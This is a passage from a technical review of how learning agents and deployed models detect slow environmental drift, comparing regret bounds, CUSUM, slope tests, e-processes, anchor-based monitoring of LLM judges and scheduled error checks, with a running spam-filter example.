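Some learning algorithms both refit and widen their set of models. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) fits the set to a sliding window of recent data, then widens it by a chosen amount. The agent plans for the best case in the set, so widening encourages exploration instead of caution. An earlier version, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explains that if the true model lies outside the widened set, the environment must already have changed considerably, which can't happen often if its total change is limited.

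### Regret when the environment never settles

Researchers who study learning in changing environments use regret to measure how much reward an agent loses by being out of date. Regret at each step is the difference between the best expected reward available then and the expected reward of the agent's action. The total over T steps is called dynamic regret because the best choice can change over time.

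Cumulative change, V, measures how much the environment moves by adding up the largest change in any choice's expected reward at each step. If rewards drift steadily at speed v for T steps, V is about vT.

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a lower limit on the worst-case regret of any method, which is a constant times

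(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The argument behind it divides time into blocks and makes one arm slightly better than the rest in each block. The advantage is a little too small for the agent to identify the best arm reliably before the block ends and the best arm may change. With two arms and a cumulative change of 10⁻⁶ per step, the blocks last about 12,600 steps and the advantage is about 0.013.

Substituting V = vT gives K^(1/3) × v^(1/3) × T, so the regret grows in proportion to time. In an unchanging environment, an agent's knowledge improves and its regret per step shrinks towards zero. Under steady drift, the agent's old knowledge goes out of date as fast as it gains new knowledge, so its regret per step levels off. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, conclude that regret can grow more slowly than time only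 if the change per step falls towards zero fast enough.

Regret that grows linearly can still be small when drift is slow. In this limit, the regret per step shrinks as v^(1/3), the same power as the shift at detection, so drift that is ten times slower produces about half as much regret per step. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a resetting algorithm that follows this pattern without being given the speed in advance. If the speed is T^(−d) over T steps, the algorithm's regret is roughly T^(1 − d/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants too, the regret over a million steps would be about 10,000 at v = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 at v = 10⁻³.

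### Why MASTER's alarms don't fire

In 2021, Wei and Luo published MASTER, an algorithm meant to give almost any reinforcement learner near-optimal regret without advance knowledge of how its environment changes. MASTER runs copies of the learner over blocks of different lengths and restarts if either of two tests detects a change. The first test checks whether average rewards are well above an earlier optimistic estimate, and the second checks whether estimates are well above the rewards the agent receives.

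Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli compared the tests' thresholds with the largest values their statistics could reach. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither statistic can exceed 1. Over a horizon of a million steps, the thresholds are about 15.6 and 5.2 even with the most favourable settings, so neither test could fire, however much the environment changed.

Under their theorem, the tests need a horizon of at least 1.24 billion steps to work, or 39 years at one step per second. The test with the higher threshold sets this minimum. The same calculation rules out the other test only for horizons below about 80 million steps. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, the minimum rises to 143 billion steps for just two arms. These limits also hold under slow drift, because they depend only on the range of possible rewards.

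In simulations of five-armed bandits lasting up to 100,000 steps, MASTER never declared a change. Methods that restarted on an alarm from a quickest change detector consistently had lower regret. With ten evenly spaced changes of 0.1 to 0.4, one such method, GLRklUCB, declared an average of 8.3 changes per run. In a harder test, each change made the worst arm the best by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05, and GLRklUCB declared an average of 1.2 changes per run. All the changes were abrupt, so the simulations are only indirect evidence about slow drift.

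### Watching the environment directly

In a later paper, *DARLING*, the same researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) report a more basic problem, an error in the proof of MASTER's regret guarantee that they could not repair. They also calculate that MASTER's tests need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes in environments with finitely many states and actions.

DARLING, their replacement, monitors rewards and transitions directly. For each state, action and possible next state, it records a 1 if the agent reached that next state and a 0 otherwise, then tests whether the average has changed. It also sets aside occasional "probing" episodes in which the agent acts at random. These give evidence about actions the agent would normally avoid, as long as it can still reach the relevant states.

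DARLING earned the most reward of the methods compared on ten simulated environments with abrupt changes, over 50,000 episodes. It also did well when the environments drifted smoothly, and in those with a finite number of states it beat the best competitor that had advance information about the change. However, its guarantees cover only abrupt changes that are far enough apart, and total reward doesn't show how soon it detected the drift.

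*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares DAL with WeightUCB at different speeds of drift in three kinds of bandit. DAL restarts after an alarm, while WeightUCB weights recent data more heavily and was given the true amount of change. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one kind of bandit and 3.4 times in another. Faster drift favoured WeightUCB in two of the three.

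Their explanation is that a slowly drifting environment looks almost stationary over the agent's recent data, so restarting is worthwhile only after the change has built up. The drift was a random walk, whose steps partly cancel, so steady drift in one direction with steps of the same size would move further. DAL's success is evidence that an agent can do well under slow drift without a quick alarm, but weaker evidence that the detector would catch steady drift in one direction.

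### Monitoring a learned world model

Monitoring becomes harder when the agent has to learn the model that it checks against. In experiments with simulated robots, Hong also tried CUSUM on the world model's prediction errors, and it raised false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. Hong attributes this to the errors, which wander even when nothing has changed. With a larger and more accurate world model, the main detector began to notice drift at essentially the same speed, because it measured surprise relative to its usual variation.

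None of Hong's main detectors detected a corruption that swung back and forth every 100 steps. Hong argues that the positive and negative swings cancel out. But the comparison with steady drift is uneven, because at the same intensity setting, the steady drift grew to 700 times the maximum size of the swings by the end of a full episode.

A moving baseline can prevent false alarms when a model's errors drift. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applied CUSUM to a simulated walker's world-model errors, comparing each value with the previous hundred or so. When gravity doubled, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later, and none of the three runs had an earlier false alarm. Yang designed the baseline to absorb slow change. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, the average error would have to rise by about one standard deviation every 11,000 frames to push the CUSUM total towards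 an alarm.

Yang cites worn motors and stiffening joints as reasons for monitoring, but simulates wear by halving the motors' strength in a single step. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

After an alarm, Yang's agent discards most of its old data. This helped when gravity doubled but hurt performance when gravity rose by only half. After the smaller increase, an agent that kept its data recovered to a score of about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. So a correct alarm can lower performance if the environment has changed only a little and the agent discards data that are still useful.

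## Which methods catch slow drift sooner, and what do they cost?

A test designed for trends helps when the operator doesn't know how fast the drift will be, but at ordinary false-alarm rates it detects drift no sooner than a well-tuned CUSUM. Very slow drift is easier to catch by comparing the system with a fixed reference, such as an old model or set of test cases. That takes extra labels or computing, and it works only if the reference dates from before the drift.

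### Fitting a slope instead of a jump

A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the data fit "something changed" than "nothing changed". To look for a trend in the spam filter's errors, it takes these steps after each message:

1. It assumes that the drift began n messages ago and numbers the messages since then from i = 1 to n.
2. It finds the upward slope that best fits the excess errors, Σi(xᵢ − p₀) / Σi².
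3. It calculates the evidence for that slope, (Σi(xᵢ − p₀))² / (2σ²Σi²).
4. It repeats the calculation for every possible n, and raises an alarm if the largest result exceeds the threshold.

A test for a jump works the same way but gives equal weight to every message since the change. With the same threshold, it detects a steady drift only about 4% later.

In 2009, Zou and colleagues compared five charts on drifting means: the EWMA, the CUSUM, a generalized EWMA that needs no assumed shift size, and two likelihood-ratio tests, one fitting a jump and the other a slope. The slope test did best when false alarms were very rare. In simulations at practical false-alarm rates, the best performers were the slope test and the generalized EWMA, which gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes.

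Han and Tsung found a similar gap between theory and practice for changes that level off. They proved that when false alarms are rare enough, a likelihood-ratio chart detects the change sooner than CUSUM unless the mean settles at exactly the size CUSUM was tuned for. But in the simulations described earlier, which allowed more false alarms, the likelihood-ratio chart took about 380 steps to detect a mean that settled at 0.125 standard deviations, while CUSUM took 325. When the mean settled at five standard deviations, the likelihood-ratio chart took 1.4 steps and CUSUM took 2.0.

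For the filter, scaling up Han and Tsung's threshold suggests that a slope test would need about 13 units of evidence to match CUSUM's false-alarm run length of 450,000 messages. The average-path delays are then:

| Drift speed v | Slope test | CUSUM, k = 0.005 | CUSUM, k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 4,100 | 3,700 | More than 15,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19,000 | 15,000 | More than 150,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 89,000 | 82,000 | More than 1.5 million |

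The slope test is slower than the well-tuned CUSUM because it tries every starting point and every slope, which makes it more likely to find a convincing trend by chance. As false alarms become rarer, however, its delay grows with the cube root of its threshold, while CUSUM's grows with the square root, so the slope test eventually becomes faster.

The last column shows a reason to use the slope test anyway. With a tolerance of 0.15, which is half a standard deviation and a common choice for abrupt shifts, CUSUM is nearly useless against slow drift. A slope test has no tolerance to set. According to *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a chart of this kind needs no tuning parameters, and when it raises an alarm it also estimates when the drift began and how fast the drift is. Like the test that Liang and colleagues built, it has to store a long window of data, but it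 needs no more labels than CUSUM does.

### Benchmarks with gradual drift

Most published comparisons use transitions that are short relative to the filter's timescale, and some of their gradual changes contain jumps. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested longer transitions than most, ranging from 500 to 20,000 examples. They used three artificial datasets, with ten versions of each, and did not retrain the classifiers after an alarm.

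DDM and EDDM were not tested on gradual drift because they had missed every abrupt drift in the same datasets. For the other error-based detectors, the delay hardly changed with the length of the transition, but the false-positive rate rose to as much as 100% for transitions of 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

That last result is odd, because the length of a transition shouldn't affect alarms raised before it starts. The drift may already have begun when those alarms were raised. MOA, the software that produced the streams, normally phases in a new concept along an S-shaped curve centred on the nominal change point. With a width of 20,000, about 12% of examples already come from the new concept 10,000 examples before the centre. If the comparison treated the centre as the start, some of its "false alarms" were early detections. The false-alarm rate is also coarse, because each stream had only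 two batches before the drift.

In *OPTWIN*, Tosi and Theobald compared detectors on seven artificial settings, two of them with gradual drift. OPTWIN splits a window of recent errors at a calculated point and tests whether the two parts differ in mean or variability. At its most sensitive, it averaged 0.17 false alarms and a delay of 156 steps. ADWIN averaged 4.39 false alarms and 132 steps, and DDM averaged 0.73 false alarms and 569 steps.

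These averages mix sudden and gradual changes, so they are weak evidence about slow drift. OPTWIN's design suggests that it would detect slow drift poorly. Its most sensitive setting guarantees detection only of shifts larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is three percentage points in the filter's error rate. In the published tests, the window holds at most 25,000 values. At v = 10⁻⁷, the error rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point over a full window, and the older data would then drop out.

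More recent measurements come from *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), which introduces a calibration monitor called PITMonitor. Calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. Farran ran PITMonitor on 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 examples before the drift began and 2,500 after. The other detectors ran with their default settings. Each entry for a type of drift gives the share of drifts caught and the average delay in examples.

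| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt drift | "Slow gradual" drift | Local drift that expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

Each detector stopped after its first alarm, and the detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100% for each of PITMonitor and ADWIN, so both caught every drift in the streams where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster and had fewer false alarms, but only PITMonitor guarantees a limit on false alarms over unlimited time. Page–Hinkley's result mostly reflects default settings that don't suit the scale of the stream.

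The "slow gradual" drift was really two abrupt changes. The stream drew equally from the old and new distributions for 500 examples, then entirely from the new one. This may be why ADWIN took 27 examples to detect it, the same number as for the abrupt drift.

The expanding drift is more informative. It affected a small region of the inputs at first, then spread in three steps across the remaining 2,500 examples. PITMonitor's delay averaged 1,919 examples, so it usually detected the drift only in the later steps. A spam filter that slowly gets worse on one kind of message could be similarly hard to catch, because the many unaffected messages dilute the evidence.

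### What it costs to check after every message

PITMonitor's guarantee comes from an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when an operator checks it, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check it after every message without raising the false-alarm rate.

CUSUM makes no such promise. If it runs for long enough, a false alarm is certain.

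PITMonitor is slower partly because the start of a change isn't known in advance. It combines tests for all possible starting times and gives later ones less weight. A test that begins at step s counts for 1/(s(s + 1)) of the total. If drift starts after 100,000 messages, the test that begins there needs about 26 units of evidence to raise an alarm on its own, though tests with nearby starting times can contribute.

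For the filter, even an ideal test that needed 26 units would take about 5,200 messages at v = 10⁻⁵, 24,000 at 10⁻⁶ and 112,000 at 10⁻⁷. These delays are roughly 40% to 60% longer than CUSUM's. The longer wait may be worthwhile if each false alarm leads to an expensive investigation.

PITMonitor has a further problem with slow drift. It records where each outcome falls within the model's forecast, then ranks that position among all the earlier ones. Once drift begins, the new positions join the comparison set, so later ones look less unusual. Farran warns that after a long stable period, the signal can fade before the evidence reaches the threshold. The running average in Page–Hinkley has the same problem, and a lifetime limit on false alarms doesn't prevent it.

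### Frozen test cases

A fixed reference can be a number, such as 10%, or a set of test cases whose correct answers people have already agreed on. Because the cases stay the same, any change in a model's score on them must come from a change in the model.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to monitor products built on language models. Companies often have a second language model, called a judge, grade the product's answers. If the average grade falls, the product may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter after an unannounced update.

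Li's method keeps a set of old answers with human grades, called "anchors". At regular intervals, the current judge grades one of them again, and an e-process tracks the gap between its grade and the human one. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so a change in this gap means the judge has changed.

The main test used streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. In one case, a newer version of Google's Gemini replaced the original judge and gave grades up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 answers, the method detected the switch in 7% of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one regrading per five answers, it detected the switch in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the method detected the switch in 83% of runs with 200 anchors.

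A Page–Hinkley test on the same 200-anchor data caught only 8% of these switches, the same as its false-alarm rate, so its alarms were essentially uninformative. A rolling significance test that Li describes as standard industry practice raised alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

A stricter judge is harder to handle because it makes a healthy product look worse. The anchors then have to trigger an alarm before the product monitor does, or soon enough afterwards. When Li told the judge to grade more strictly, the method wrongly attributed the decline to the product in 29 of 120 runs if it waited up to 50 answers for the anchor alarm, and in 10 of 120 if it waited up to 300. Waiting longer delays the diagnosis but requires no more labels.

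The larger setup cost about 64% as much as having the main judge grade every answer. The anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that and also required human grades at the start. A version that cost 21% as much as full grading missed most real declines in the product.

Li tested only sudden changes in the judge. A slow change would build up relative to a stable reference, because the original gap stays fixed. But the size of each bet in Li's e-process depends on the average of all past gaps, which would respond slowly after a long stable period, much as DDM's average does.

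Anchors also go out of date. A set of messages from last year contains none of this year's spam, so a filter can keep a perfect score on it while missing all the new spam. People may also change their minds about what counts as a good answer. Li recommends regrading the anchors from time to time, but this also resets the baseline. Keeping the original grades alongside the new ones would preserve the record of the total change.

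### A frozen model kept only for comparison

To see change in the environment, the operator can instead freeze the model. Suppose the spam filter retrains continually while the mail drifts at v = 10⁻⁷. After a million messages, a copy that was never retrained has an error rate of 20%, which reflects the whole drift. The retrained filter's error rate is about 10.1%, because retraining has offset almost all of the drift.

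One batch of 200 labelled messages would usually be enough to detect the ten-point rise in the frozen copy's error rate. In a sample of that size, chance typically moves the measured rate by two or three points.

The static forest that Minato and colleagues tested had the same advantage, but it was about 24 points less accurate than the adaptive forest after a severe shift. A frozen copy used only for comparison avoids that loss because nobody acts on its answers. It still needs computing power and a few fresh labels. It also can't show whether the filter itself caused the drift, which requires a holdout group or random assignment.

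### When the baseline is already drifting

A fixed reference can delay detection if the error rate is already drifting when the reference is measured. Suppose the operator estimates the filter's normal error rate from its first 10,000 messages, while the rate is climbing at v = 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 10.5% instead of 10%, and CUSUM raises an alarm 20,000 messages after the drift began instead of 15,000. The delay is even longer if the operator also chooses the threshold so that this drifting data seldom causes an alarm.

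*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes an extreme case in which three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns and had to keep track of things like a budget or a warehouse's stock. When the full conversation stayed in the models' context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

The decline began at the first turn, even in the conversations whose questions never got harder. Those conversations were meant to serve as the monitors' baseline. In most configurations, no alarm threshold for accuracy could keep false alarms below 5%, because the baseline data included the decline.

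Şenol also ran a control that replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. This removed the collapse, so the only drift left was a planned change in question difficulty. A CUSUM rule on accuracy caught this drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

A clean baseline was therefore not enough, but the rule also couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, because it averaged 20 turns at a time and ignored its first 20 averages. In two of the three schedules, the first change came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction compared each turn with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. It caught 13 to 15 of the 18 drifting conversations on each model, but with Llama-3 it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable ones.

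Combining conversations worked better than adjusting the rule. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy had to fall by about 50 points for a single conversation to give an 80% chance of timely detection. When six conversations were combined at each turn, a fall of 20 points was enough, and with 18 conversations, a fall of 10 points was enough. However, someone has to label all the conversations, and the method helps only if they drift together.

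Measures that needed no labels were a poor substitute for labeled ones. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the conversation, while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model's answers had come to rely consistently on the same wrong account of the situation.

### Checking on a schedule

A change detector tests whether the error rate has changed. An operator can also check whether the error rate is still acceptable, which catches drift that has made it unacceptable, however slowly that happened.

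Suppose the operator labels a random 1,000 of every 50,000 messages and requires 95% confidence that the error rate is below 15%. A filter whose error rate is still 10% would fail fewer than one check in a thousand, while one that has reached 15% would fail about 94% of checks. The checks require labels for 2% of the mail, whereas CUSUM as described so far requires the outcome of every message.

Scheduled checks work for slow drift but fail on fast drift. Between two checks, the error rate rises by half a percentage point at v = 10⁻⁷, but by 50 percentage points at v = 10⁻⁵. An operator who can't rule out fast drift also needs a detector.

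A limit on the error rate also limits accumulated harm only loosely. If the filter's error rate rises steadily from 10% to the limit of 15%, the filter makes 125 excess errors along the way when v = 10⁻⁵ and 12,500 when v = 10⁻⁷. With CUSUM, the figure for the slower drift is 333. Lowering the limit would reduce the excess, but the checks would then need more labels to tell a good filter from a bad one.

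*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system. It labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit exceeds 20%, the system stops acting on its predictions and passes cases to a person, then retrains or returns to an earlier validated model. The table gives results for one stream, in which a model classified tissue images from a series of hospitals.

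| Response to drift | Total cost | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 |
| Choose a response without the error check | 18.7 | 7 |
| Choose a response with the error check | 24.6 | 0 |

The researchers set the costs at 0.05 units for a label, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 12 for retraining. Different values would change the comparison. With these values, retraining on a schedule had the highest cost of these four responses and left nine violations, because it never tested whether the current model was good enough. The pattern was the same on an artificial stream that included some gradual drift. The hospital stream changed abruptly from one site to the next, so its results only indirectly support using checks against slow drift.

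Retraining without a diagnosis can also waste labels. In *What Changed?*, each retraining used 2,000 labels but raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points when only the inputs had changed. In the same paper, delaying labels by 1,000 examples delayed the monitor's detection of real drift by exactly 1,000 examples.

### Limiting how far a model can move

Many small updates can move a model far from the last tested version. One safeguard is to limit the total change from that version, regardless of the size of each update.

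The simplest way to measure how far a classifier has moved from its validated version is to count how often the two disagree on the same inputs, which requires no labels. The disagreement rate is also an upper bound on how much accuracy the current version has lost on those inputs. If two spam filters disagree on 5% of messages, the current filter's error rate on that mail is at most five percentage points higher than the validated filter's would be.

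The limit can also stop useful learning. In the earlier example, the frozen filter has an error rate of 20% after a million messages and the retrained filter has one of 10.1%, so they must disagree on at least 9.9% of messages. With a 5% limit on disagreement, the current filter's error rate could not fall below 15%.

The operator can avoid this loss by validating the current filter and making it the new reference. At v = 10⁻⁷, the two versions would reach the limit after about 510,000 messages at the latest. One check with 1,000 labels, a small number for that much mail, would then let the filter keep learning.

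The validation has to include an absolute standard, such as an error rate below 15%, to prevent small losses from building up as they did in the simulations of medical software updates. The operator also needs to keep some scheduled checks, because the two versions may agree and both be wrong. For example, if a new kind of spam gets past both filters, their disagreement doesn't rise.

### Several time scales at once

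An operator who prefers a moving reference can cover a wider range of drift speeds by using several with different memory lengths. The 10,000-message memory used earlier hides any drift slower than 5 × 10⁻⁷. A memory of 100,000 messages lowers that limit to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a memory of a million lowers it to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Three CUSUM tests with these references can use the same labels, but together they would raise up to three times as many false alarms as one. Raising the threshold from 50 to about 60 would restore the combined run length to roughly 450,000 messages. With a fixed reference, the same increase would lengthen the delay at v = 10⁻⁵ only from 3,700 to 4,000 messages. The test with the longest memory would detect a drift of 10⁻⁷ after about 87,000 messages.

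*What Changed?* describes a related design that runs several e-processes with a single shared allowance for false alarms. The gaps between their start times grow by a constant factor. If eleven tests split the allowance equally, each would need about 2.4 more units of evidence. For a test that would otherwise need 3.5 units, this would lengthen the delay under steady drift by about 19%. Eleven time scales, each twice as long as the last, would run from 1,000 messages to about a million.
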